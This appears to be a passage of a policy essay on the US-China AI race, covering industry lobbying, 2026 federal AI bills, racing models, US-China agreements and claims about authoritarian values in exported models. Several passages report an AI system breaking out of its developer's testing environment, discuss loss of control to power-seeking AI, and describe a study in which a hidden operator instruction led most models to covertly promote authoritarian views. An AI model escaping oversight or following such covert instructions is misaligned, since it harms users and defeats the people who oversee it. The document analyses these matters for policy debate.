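*When the Chips Are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, 2026), the paper behind Transformer's article, traces how the industry has used the race. Defence contractors stood to gain government contracts. Scale AI, whose chief executive told a House subcommittee that China was outspending America on AI, won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. AI developers wanted data centres, government customers and lighter rules. In August 2025 OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a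 political fund, Leading the Future, which raised more than $100 million to support friendly candidates and oppose policies that would help China gain superiority in AI. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that merging economic and security goals also wins the companies government patronage, possibly including from foreign governments.

Some officials had worked at the same firms. Michael Kratsios, one of Trump's leading AI appointees, had been a managing director at Scale AI, and Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz.

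These financial interests don't make the argument false. Scale AI would have profited from a bigger Pentagon budget whether or not the country needed one, so its profit is no evidence either way. Nvidia gains from chip sales to China and Anthropic would gain from a ban, so if a financial interest were enough to refute a claim, it would be false both that export controls help the United States win and that they don't. The critics have connections as well. Transformer discloses that its main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, has close links to Anthropic and funded two research institutes, RAND and CSET, that seem to have influenced Biden's policy.

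A speaker's interests matter most when listeners have to take the speaker's word for something. If a company estimates how much a law would cost it, the estimate needs outside checking, because only the company has seen its accounts. The company's interests matter less when it says that two state laws conflict, because anyone can read the laws and check.

Interests also influence which arguments lawmakers hear. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and Leach found that speakers described some alternative forms of regulation as infeasible or even anti-American. Even if everything said at such hearings were true, a senator could come away with a one-sided view.

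### The bills before Congress in late 2026

By the summer of 2026 some members of Congress were using the race to argue for regulation. In July Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have required independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, quotes the Republican Erin Houchin as saying that innovation and guardrails are both necessary "to stay ahead of our adversaries". Houchin was responding to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. This version of the argument is plausible too, since American companies could lose customers and public support after a serious accident.

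The sponsors also wanted to prevent a patchwork of state rules. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, their original bill would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, while generally letting states regulate how people use AI. It replaced a draft called the Great American AI Act, which went further. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged that draft the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. Bullock also writes that the White House's attitude changed markedly in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its unusual hacking ability. Until then the administration had mostly dismissed concerns about AI's security risks and tried to block state safety laws.

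Congress had three serious frontier AI bills to consider by 4 December, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte has not formally joined, contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before any use, even internal use.

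The race is largely missing from the case for the stricter bills. The three sponsors of the SAFE AI Act never mention China in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by Sara Jacobs's office. They talk about models that break out of test environments and companies that write their own rules, and the Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, wants to leave room for Utah's safeguards. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, likewise emphasises agents that escape their developers' control.

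Opponents can still use the race argument against one part of the SAFE AI Act. That part would let the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, limit how fast a developer's models improve and set minimum levels of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Unlike a duty to publish a safety plan, a limit on the pace of American progress could erase the US lead if China didn't slow down too. This would not happen soon, because most of the bill's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law, which would be mid-2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027.

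## What racing does to safety and to agreement with Beijing

A law that slowed American AI companies could shrink the United States' lead over China. Racing without such laws is also risky, because developers in a hurry have less time to make sure their systems do what people want. The size of that risk depends on how close the race is and how much each side would hate to lose it.

### How much safety a lead can buy

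*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability, c, and chooses a level of precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

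Every team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's abilities, with the leader ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can win only by cutting its own safety below s − d. Winning would then be worth slightly less than s − d to the rival, because that is its chance of success. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect s(1 − e). The rival has no reason to overtake as long as

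s(1 − e) ≥ s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most d/e, or 1 if that is lower, without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the limit is 0.4. If the leader chose 0.6, the rival would overtake, because it would get 0.3 by staying behind and almost 0.4 by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4 and winning.

| Lead (d) | Enmity (e) | Most safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
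|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

Both sides of the argument about racing can cite this result. A bigger lead increases safety, as Aschenbrenner and Anthropic hope, but greater enmity reduces it. A policy that widened the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 1 would lower safety from 0.4 to 0.3. Export controls could plausibly have both effects, since they slow China down and give it a grievance.

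Armstrong and his co-authors also averaged over all the leads that could arise when teams' abilities vary at random. If abilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is complete, their formulas give a 67 per cent chance of disaster with two teams and 83 per cent with five. Halving the enmity lowers the two-team figure to 42 per cent. They were surprised to find that information can increase the danger. Two teams that know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own, face a 50 per cent chance of disaster instead of 67, because neither can tell that its rival is close behind. This complicates arms control, because inspectors who check whether a country is keeping a promise may also learn how close it is in the race.

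The model fixes the lead from the start, whereas governments race partly to widen it. When abilities are known, the leader always wins, so competition makes the result more dangerous without changing who wins. Both teams feel the same enmity and know exactly how much safety precautions slow them down. They can't steal each other's work, go to war or sign a treaty. The model also excludes enmity above 1, which would describe a government that preferred a disaster to its rival's victory. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that this attitude has a precedent in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

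### Losing, fighting and losing control

Rendall and his co-authors see three dangers in an AI race with China: the United States could lose, the race could lead to war, and people could lose control of the AI.

Racing could itself lead to an American defeat, though its supporters tend to treat defeat as a risk only of not racing. If Beijing isn't yet trying to build superintelligence first, an American sprint could provoke it into trying, and it might succeed. The United States would be more likely to win, but theft or a better method could change that.

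A race could lead to war because it would speed up the automation of armed forces and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues fear that a nuclear power losing ground might even let AI decide when to launch, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating that decision. Analysts can count planes and missiles, but they have no reliable way to measure what a rival's AI can do. Two governments could go to war each expecting to win, and one might not know that the other had already hacked its systems. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and its disputed status could already bring the US and China into conflict.

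Loss of control is the danger that earlier arms races didn't have. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. A race leaves less time and fewer people to work on preventing this. It also lets the least careful developer decide whether a dangerous system gets built. If ten groups independently judge whether such a system is safe to build, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will go ahead.

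In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain how speed itself harms safety research. If a race doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI and use it in their work before a more capable one replaces it. Much safety research also consists of testing for dangerous abilities, and finding one is of little use to a developer that can't stop without falling behind.

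Even a complete technical solution would leave other dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list misuse of obedient AI by whoever controls it, a war to stop a rival from getting it, a series of smaller shocks that together bring down a society, and a gradual transfer of power to machines because any company or government that resisted would fall behind. Preventing most of these also requires new laws and agreements, which take time to negotiate however capable AI becomes.

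### The trap in the argument for racing

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing using only the assumptions behind the case for it. These are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. If both are true, China would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its survival, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished.

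They see three ways the United States could avoid such an attack. China might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States wouldn't need to either. The Americans might keep the project secret, but its buildings, power use and supply chains would probably reveal it. Or China might hold off attacking because it thought it could win the race. In that case the race would be very close, and neither side would have time for safety.

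If Chinese spies can steal the research, the American lead disappears, but security good enough to stop them gives China a stronger reason to attack. One country could gain a decisive advantage over every other only if its AI improved extremely fast. That would also make loss of control more likely, because methods for controlling one generation of AI might fail on the next before anyone had replaced them.

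This is a good answer to someone who shares Aschenbrenner's expectations. It is much weaker against people who want the United States to stay ahead in AI generally but don't expect superintelligence to decide everything. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a country can seek such a lead without racing to superintelligence. The argument about war also depends on Beijing believing in superintelligence firmly enough to bomb a nuclear power's data centres over it. As long as China's leaders are less sure than that, the United States could race without being attacked, though it couldn't know how long that would last.

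### If only one side holds back

People who favour racing have two main replies. The first is Aschenbrenner's point that whoever is ahead can use the lead to work on safety, which the formula d/e supports. Anthropic did something like this on a small scale in 2026, when it gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview so that they could repair their software. The second reply, which *Against racing to AGI* acknowledges, is that safety researchers may need the most advanced models, both to study and to use as assistants.

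But a lead improves safety only if whoever holds it uses the extra time to make AI safer. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner assumed this would happen, while the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. A company ahead of its rivals could also use the time to build something still more powerful, and its investors would probably prefer that. The US government could prevent this by making companies delay, but opponents of regulation say a delay would lose the race.

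The other reply is that restraint by one side may only change who wins. Katzke and Futerman show how a sensible government could reason this way. Suppose Washington sees a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad, whether or not China controls the system. Building one is then the smaller risk, even though it might end in human extinction. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one below 10 per cent would reverse the decision.

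Armstrong's rules allow a rough check of the claim that one-sided restraint changes only the winner. Take the lead of 0.2 and the enmity of 0.5 again, and suppose the leader commits itself to complete safety whatever the rival does. The rival can now win with a safety of almost 0.8, so the chance of disaster falls from 60 per cent to about 20. The leader's expected result is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, the same as from winning at a safety of 0.4. With this lead, it would not do better by holding back at any level of enmity. Restraint in this example lets the rival win, but it also makes the outcome much safer because the rival needs to sacrifice less safety to win. The model assumes that both teams fear disaster equally, so it does not establish whether a Chinese winner would be that careful.

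Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument against racing depends heavily on how the rival responds. They start with a prisoner's dilemma and lower the payoffs from racing to reflect its dangers. Each country then gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the one that is better whatever the rival does. Strictly speaking they are right, because a country whose rival holds back gets 3 either way. But if the rival races, a country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so with these payoffs any doubt about the rival makes racing the better choice. Their argument therefore also requires that a country can make its rival less likely to race by holding back. They decline to say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think no rival ever is.

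A government might also stop its rival by threatening sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed such a system in 2025, called "mutual assured AI malfunction". Each power would be ready to disable any project that came close to superintelligence, through covert sabotage, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, missiles. This was a considerable change of emphasis for Schmidt, who had told Americans in 2021 that they must win the AI competition. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such threats could gain time, but worry that if computer defences improved until only missiles could stop a project, one mistaken report about a data centre might start a nuclear war. Threats against data centres also would not stop the spread of better algorithms, which would eventually let developers manage with fewer chips.

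### How race talk could produce a race

A false belief that China is racing could become true because Americans act on it. Suppose American officials say that China is racing for superintelligence. They loosen domestic rules and tighten chip export controls, while prominent Americans publish plans to use AI for lasting military superiority. Chinese leaders read those plans and decide that coming second is too dangerous. They start a large AGI programme, and the American officials cite it as proof that they were right.

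Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that American racing could convince Beijing that it must race to avoid domination. It could also convince Beijing that the United States would never agree to mutual restraint, even if that were untrue. The second belief alone would ruin cooperation in a stag hunt.

The Cold War offers a partial precedent. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union had fewer long-range missiles than the United States, but American politicians warned that it had far more. The United States nevertheless deployed about a thousand land-based missiles in the 1960s, and the Soviet Union had caught up by the end of the decade. It is harder to establish how much of the Soviet build-up was a response to the American one, because the Soviet armed forces had their own reasons to want missiles.

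The same difficulty arises with AI. Evidence that American talk had caused a Chinese race would include speeches or internal documents in which Chinese leaders cited American plans as their reason for pursuing AGI, and a shift towards secrecy and one centralised programme soon after a major American announcement. Analysts would have to rule out other causes, above all chip controls, which push China towards self-reliance whatever Americans say, and progress in AI itself, which gives every government a reason to pay attention. The best test would be a period when the talk changed but the technology and the trade rules did not.

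Events so far support only a weak version of the claim. China's 2017 plan already called AI a focus of international competition, before most of the American talk of a race. The White House published *Winning the Race* in July 2025. The next major Chinese document, the AI+ Initiative, came out a month later; it was about adoption and did not mention AGI. Beijing had probably been drafting it for some time, so it is weak evidence either way, but it doesn't look like the response of a government that had just decided to race.

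In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum gave three signs that no AGI race was under way: governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries and leading laboratories, and many frontier models had open weights. Chinese companies still release their weights, but movement between the two countries has become harder since Chinese authorities told leading researchers to avoid the United States. If Chinese developers began to withhold their best models on government orders, that would be much stronger evidence of a race than any speech.

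### How much trust an agreement needs

Katzke and Futerman think the US and China are in a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing, so a country that expects the other to hold back does better by holding back too. Supporters of racing often assume that an agreement would need almost perfect inspection because each side would cheat at the first opportunity, which is true in a prisoner's dilemma.

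Let p be the probability that the other country keeps its promise. Holding back is worth 10p, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above one ninth, so a country should keep the agreement even if it thinks there is only a 12 per cent chance that its rival will. This result depends on the very high value of 10 assigned to mutual restraint. If mutual restraint is worth 6 to each country, a race 3 to each, racing alone 5 and holding back alone 1, a country needs to be about 67 per cent confident that its rival will hold back. Inspection has to be good enough to provide the confidence that the payoffs require.

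Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control often fails because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating also reveal military secrets. Arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell the banned technology from civilian versions and when that technology isn't used throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general meets neither condition, but argue that a superintelligence project would meet both because it would need enormous data centres that satellites could see.

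That argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now. AI already does a growing share of AI research, and a company can run that research in the same data centres that serve its customers. A satellite can show that a data centre exists and roughly how much power it uses, but not what its chips are doing. Inspectors would need access to the chips or to the company's records, which both governments would regard as a much bigger concession. Katzke and Futerman also note that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or learned to train with much less computing power.

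### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping's 2026 meetings offer some evidence of what their governments can agree on while they compete. In Beijing in May, the two leaders decided to start a new round of talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials thought such talks would help the United States by giving it insight into China's advances and weaknesses. China can presumably learn about American weaknesses in the same way.

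In September, after three days of meetings in Washington, the US and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. They also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. Two days later, China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

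The White House and China's State Council described the agreement in almost the same words, and both statements appear in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). But their accounts differed even on the minor matter of what to call the technology. The White House called it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind, which is also what the term means in these agreements. The State Council called it AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term.

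Berkowitz pointed out that neither government explained what counted as an incident or how much it would have to tell the other. EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, reported that in the middle of that month there was still no public word on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. These details matter because a government that reports the escape of one of its companies' models is admitting that its safeguards failed and revealing what the model can do. The channel is most likely to help in cases such as a model attacking foreign computers, when the government has good reason to say quickly that nobody ordered the attack.

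On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a report on his speech, says that in September Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). On 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026).

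The day after the Shenzhen meeting, which lasted about an hour, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major" military actions and operations. The first wording would cover a drone that picks its own target, while the second might cover only the order to start an offensive. The new understanding extends one from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

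The understanding would also be very hard to verify. An inspector examining a drone could not tell whether a person would approve its next attack, and an army could change the software in minutes. Even an honest army could satisfy the rule with an officer who approved hundreds of targets an hour without studying any of them. It may still do some good, because it gives officers on both sides a reason to object to fully automatic systems, and neither government wants to start a war by mistake.

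None of these agreements required either country to give up any capability, and neither would gain much by cheating. They show that rivals can cooperate where their interests overlap. Rendall and colleagues recall a similar case from the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But the 2026 agreements don't show that either government would build AI more slowly in return for a promise from the other.

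Competition has meanwhile continued. Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said afterwards that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American companies to keep their lead. Disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved, and Ng quotes a consultant, George Chen, who thought it was easier to build trust over farm trade. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If the two governments ever want to limit how powerful AI systems become, they will first need a shared way to measure that power, and the planned exchange of testing methods could help them develop one.

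## The claim that authoritarian rule could be built into AI used worldwide

Some people fear that Chinese AI models will spread the Chinese Communist Party's restrictions on speech, shaping what people outside the Party's rule learn about the world. Even an agreement to limit the most powerful AI wouldn't address this concern, because a model half a year behind the frontier is good enough for most chatbots, office software and customer service, and a free one may find users almost anywhere.

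AI infrastructure means the models, hosted services, data centres and networks on which other people's products depend. A bank's help desk can run on a model that its customers have never heard of. A governance model is a set of rules on who may say, see and know what. In China the Party decides which political subjects are off limits, and companies have to enforce those limits on their users. The claim is that countries that build on Chinese infrastructure will import some of this governance model too. It has five premises:

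1. Chinese law makes developers build political control into their systems.
2. The systems that China exports contain that control.
3. The control survives when others host or adapt the system.
4. People outside China adopt the systems widely.
5. Adoption changes what users learn or how states rule.

Premise 3 matters only for open-weight models, because someone in Nairobi who uses DeepSeek's own app gets whatever DeepSeek chooses to provide. Premise 5 contains two claims, and the first requires much less to be true. A Kenyan student could get a misleading answer about the Tiananmen Square massacre without Kenya changing how it treats its newspapers.

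The effect could also be widespread but small. Suppose a chatbot answers ten million questions a day, one in a thousand concerns a subject that Beijing restricts, and half of those answers are distorted. The chatbot would then give 5,000 misleading answers a day, or one in 2,000. How much they matter depends on whether users have other sources and check them.

### Who makes the argument

OpenAI contrasted "democratic" with "authoritarian" AI in its March 2025 submission on the White House's AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, wanted "American-led AI built on democratic principles" to prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI". He listed three principles: free competition, freedom for developers and users to direct AI tools within common safety standards, and preventing governments from using AI to control their citizens or coerce other states. By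 this definition, whether AI is democratic depends largely on who uses it and how, and not on what a model says about politics.

Lehane proposed sorting countries into three tiers. Those that used AI to give their citizens more freedom could join the first, while China and a few aligned countries would form the third and have no access to "democratic AI systems". He also called DeepSeek "state-controlled" and warned that the Party could compel it to manipulate its models. That label goes beyond the evidence, because Meinhardt and colleagues found that DeepSeek had little or no direct state help before its success. The warning could still hold if DeepSeek isn't state-controlled, since private Chinese companies must also obey Chinese law.

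Anthropic has made a stronger claim. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) told a House committee that AI from authoritarian nations would be "inescapably intertwined and imbued with authoritarianism", whatever its builders wanted. He mentioned a test of DeepSeek's R1 as a content moderator, in which it was harsher on criticism of human rights violations, including violations outside China. Such a moderator would be more worrying than a chatbot that avoids a few Chinese subjects, because it would restrict what people outside China can say about their own governments. But tests of one company's models can't establish that the bias is inescapable, which would mean that nobody could remove it.

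Clark's colleague Chhabra (2025) told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that the country with the most widely adopted AI infrastructure would strongly influence whether AI advances democratic or authoritarian values. Abiri notes that Vice President JD Vance cautioned European allies against "partnering with" authoritarian regimes.

OpenAI and Anthropic make this argument and sell alternatives to Chinese AI, but people without a rival product make it too. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, titled part of his testimony to Congress "Exporting Tech Authoritarianism". The China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence* lists the "export of information control" among its concerns. The US State and Commerce Departments have put standard questions to Chinese models in Chinese and English and graded how closely the answers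 followed the Party line, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard as *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*.

Wang (2026) makes the claim most fully in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, arguing that developers build the Party's information controls into Chinese models and that the controls can remain when someone abroad fine-tunes a model for local use. Lehane, by contrast, fears compulsion. An order from Beijing could change DeepSeek's hosted service overnight, or the next model it releases. Wang's argument also applies to a copy that a company in Brazil has already downloaded, which such an order couldn't change.

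Wang describes a second route, through diplomacy. In 2023 Xi Jinping introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for respecting other countries' sovereignty and obeying their laws. A Chinese action plan in 2025 repeated the emphasis on sovereignty and mentioned privacy, but not free expression or access to information. Wang fears that wider acceptance of these principles would give governments more power over what their citizens can say and read.

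### Beijing's answer and the sceptics

The Chinese government presents its AI exports as help for countries that richer ones have shut out. In June 2026 the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should not belong to major countries or be a field for their rivalry, Xinhua reported in *AI not owned by major countries* (2026). The next month China's state broadcaster asked another spokesperson, Lin Jian, about The Economist's claim that Chinese open-source AI was a trap. Lin replied that China opposed "drawing lines along ideological difference and conducting technological blockade", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026* (2026). At the same briefing, responding to an American report on Chinese and Russian influence in general, he dismissed talk of "authoritarian expansion" as a false narrative.

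A day later, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes over five years and promised 30 countries the use of a Chinese weather-warning system. Poorer countries may benefit a good deal from such offers. But a free model can be both useful and censored, so the offers don't refute the charge of censorship, and Lin didn't refute it either.

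Beijing's language about sovereignty provides a better answer. If every country sets its own rules and Chinese companies obey them, a Chinese system used in Kenya should follow Kenyan law rather than the Party's. Wang would object that this protects the Kenyan government's freedom to choose but does little for Kenyan citizens. That objection changes the claim from China spreading the Party's own list of forbidden subjects to China spreading the idea that each state may control information as it likes.

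Some sceptics reject the contrast between democratic and authoritarian AI altogether. In *The paradox that is free and open technology from ‘autocratic’ China*, Lo called it the "most outlandish criticism" of DeepSeek, whose models are open while OpenAI's are mostly closed. Lo writes for the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba bought in 2016. He is right that DeepSeek gives users more freedom to copy and alter its models. But that freedom is less useful to someone who only asks a chatbot questions and doesn't know what its answers leave out.

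Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, argues that American technology companies that support the Trump administration "are actively contributing to the unravelling of an international order" based on law and democracy. Tech Policy Press, which quotes Schaake, also objects to the assumption that other countries must choose between American and Chinese AI. These are good reasons for Europeans to worry about depending on either country, but they don't show that Chinese models are free of political control.

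### Domestic repression, cultural bias and supplier power

The infrastructure claim is different from the older worry that authoritarian states use AI against their own people. China could watch its citizens with AI that no foreigner ever used, and a foreign government could buy a camera system without adopting any Chinese rules on speech. Repression in Xinjiang is therefore evidence about the Party's aims, but little evidence about what a Qwen model will do in Brazil.

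Models also have cultural biases, which they absorb from their training text whether or not a government wants them to. *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, a paper from December 2025, compared Chinese models with people's answers to two large surveys of moral values. It reports that the models tended to reproduce American values, despite Beijing's instruction to promote socialist ones, and suggests that English training text and American training methods may be the reason. A model could share an average American's views on family and fairness and still refuse to discuss Tiananmen, so this result doesn't refute the claim about censorship. It does count against Clark's broader statement that AI systems reflect the societies that build them.

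A supplier that doesn't control what its customers read still has power over them, because it can cut off their service. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies anywhere in the world from its services if they are majority-owned by firms based in China or other restricted regions, as Chhabra told the Senate. A Singapore company with a Chinese parent could lose its AI service this way. A downloaded Chinese model carries less of this risk, so a country could reasonably choose one even if it dislikes the model's politics.

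### Three hard cases

The developer's nationality often gives an incomplete picture of who controls a system. These three arrangements show how much depends on the host.

| Arrangement | Who can read the questions | Who can change the model | Whose laws bind the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own app, used in Kenya | DeepSeek | DeepSeek | China's and Kenya's |
| DeepSeek's weights on a German company's server | The German company | The German company | Germany's and the EU's |
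| OpenAI's model in an Emirati data centre | OpenAI, and possibly its local partner | OpenAI | America's and the UAE's |

The United Arab Emirates, an autocratic monarchy, was the first country to join OpenAI's programme of overseas data centres. Lehane called the project, Stargate UAE, a chance to innovate on "democratic rails", according to Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*. OpenAI said it would help the country provide AI services that uphold democratic values across Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Asia, according to Computer Weekly's *Autocratic UAE gets democratic artificial intelligence*. But a sceptic in MEA Tech Watch's *OpenAI’s “Stargate UAE” Sparks Debate Over AI, Democracy, and Authoritarianism* expected the country's existing limits on speech to apply to OpenAI. The Preamble's *Partnering with an Authoritarian Regime* raises the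 possibility that customising ChatGPT for such a government would only make censorship more efficient.

The Middle East Institute defends such partnerships by arguing that China would quickly take America's place if Washington turned Gulf states away. That may be true, but the argument is about rivalry with China and would hold even if the Emirati service were heavily censored. Lehane's tiers also mix alliance with democracy, because the first would include American allies as well as countries committed to democratic AI. An autocracy could therefore qualify as an ally. The Emirati project would fit his principles only if users there could get the same political answers as users elsewhere and the government couldn't use the system to watch them.

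The second case is a Chinese open-weight model on a European server. Beijing doesn't control the running service, so any remaining political control must be in the weights. The host can test for it and try to remove it, but Wang cites China Media Project research showing that some companies tried to remove it from a DeepSeek model and failed, while others didn't try. The remaining danger is real but limited, and it depends on premise 3 and how careful the host is.

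The third case is political pressure from a democratic government. On 23 July 2025, Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". According to *Information Access of the Oppressed* (2026), it prohibits federal agencies from buying models that incorporate concepts such as "unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". The paper compares the order with Beijing's rule that generative AI must not violate "core socialist values". In both countries, officials decide which ideas count as a defect in a model.

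The Chinese rules reach much further than the American order. An American company that ignores the order can lose federal contracts, but it can still sell the same model to everyone else, newspapers can criticize the policy, and judges can overturn it. A Chinese company that defies the content rules can't lawfully offer its service to the public at home, and it has no independent court to appeal to. Defenders of the order can also say that it demands neutrality and that a government may choose what it buys. But the ideas it singles out come from one side of American politics, so a cautious developer has reason to train its models to avoid that side's arguments. If a separate version for the government costs too much, the developer may sell the altered model to everyone, including customers abroad who had no vote in electing the president who signed the order.

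### Whether the developer's nationality is the right test

The most direct evidence on whether a developer's country matters comes from *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026), which tested 17 models from China, the European Union, Russia and the United States. It used 15 psychological questionnaires, 120 invented situations and 1,000 realistic writing tasks on political issues to look for support for harsh punishment by authorities, obedience to them and strict adherence to tradition. The developer's country did not predict the results. Grok 4.1 (United States), EuroLLM (EU) and GigaChat (Russia) gave the most authoritarian responses overall.

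The operator's instructions made much more difference. When the researchers added a hidden instruction to secretly promote authoritarian views, 15 of the 17 models promoted those views more than they had without it. The exceptions were an American model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a Russian one, YandexGPT 5 Lite. An operator in any country could therefore use most of these models to promote authoritarian views without retraining them.

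This doesn't show that Chinese models are free of censorship. Only two of the 17 models were Chinese, the researchers asked every question in English, and a model can oppose blind obedience in general while avoiding the subjects that Beijing restricts. Einwiller and colleagues also acknowledge a contrary result in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024). Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked models to describe many political figures and found that the models' judgements partly matched their creators' ideology. The language of the question also affected the answers. Fortune (2026) reports a similar effect in an American model, Claude Sonnet, whose answers in Chinese were usually more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than its answers in English.

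A model's nationality is also hard to assign. Two of the Russian models in the AuAu tests, QVikhr and T-Pro, are derived from Alibaba's Qwen3, and so is Singapore's national model. A single national label leaves out either their Chinese origin or the changes their later developers made.

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six government AI systems, from the United States to China, and found features that enable authoritarian practices, including weak oversight, under both democratic and autocratic governments. They had expected these features to vary significantly with the type of regime. However, they chose systems used for surveillance, predictive policing or information control, so their comparison can't show that such abuses are equally common or severe everywhere.

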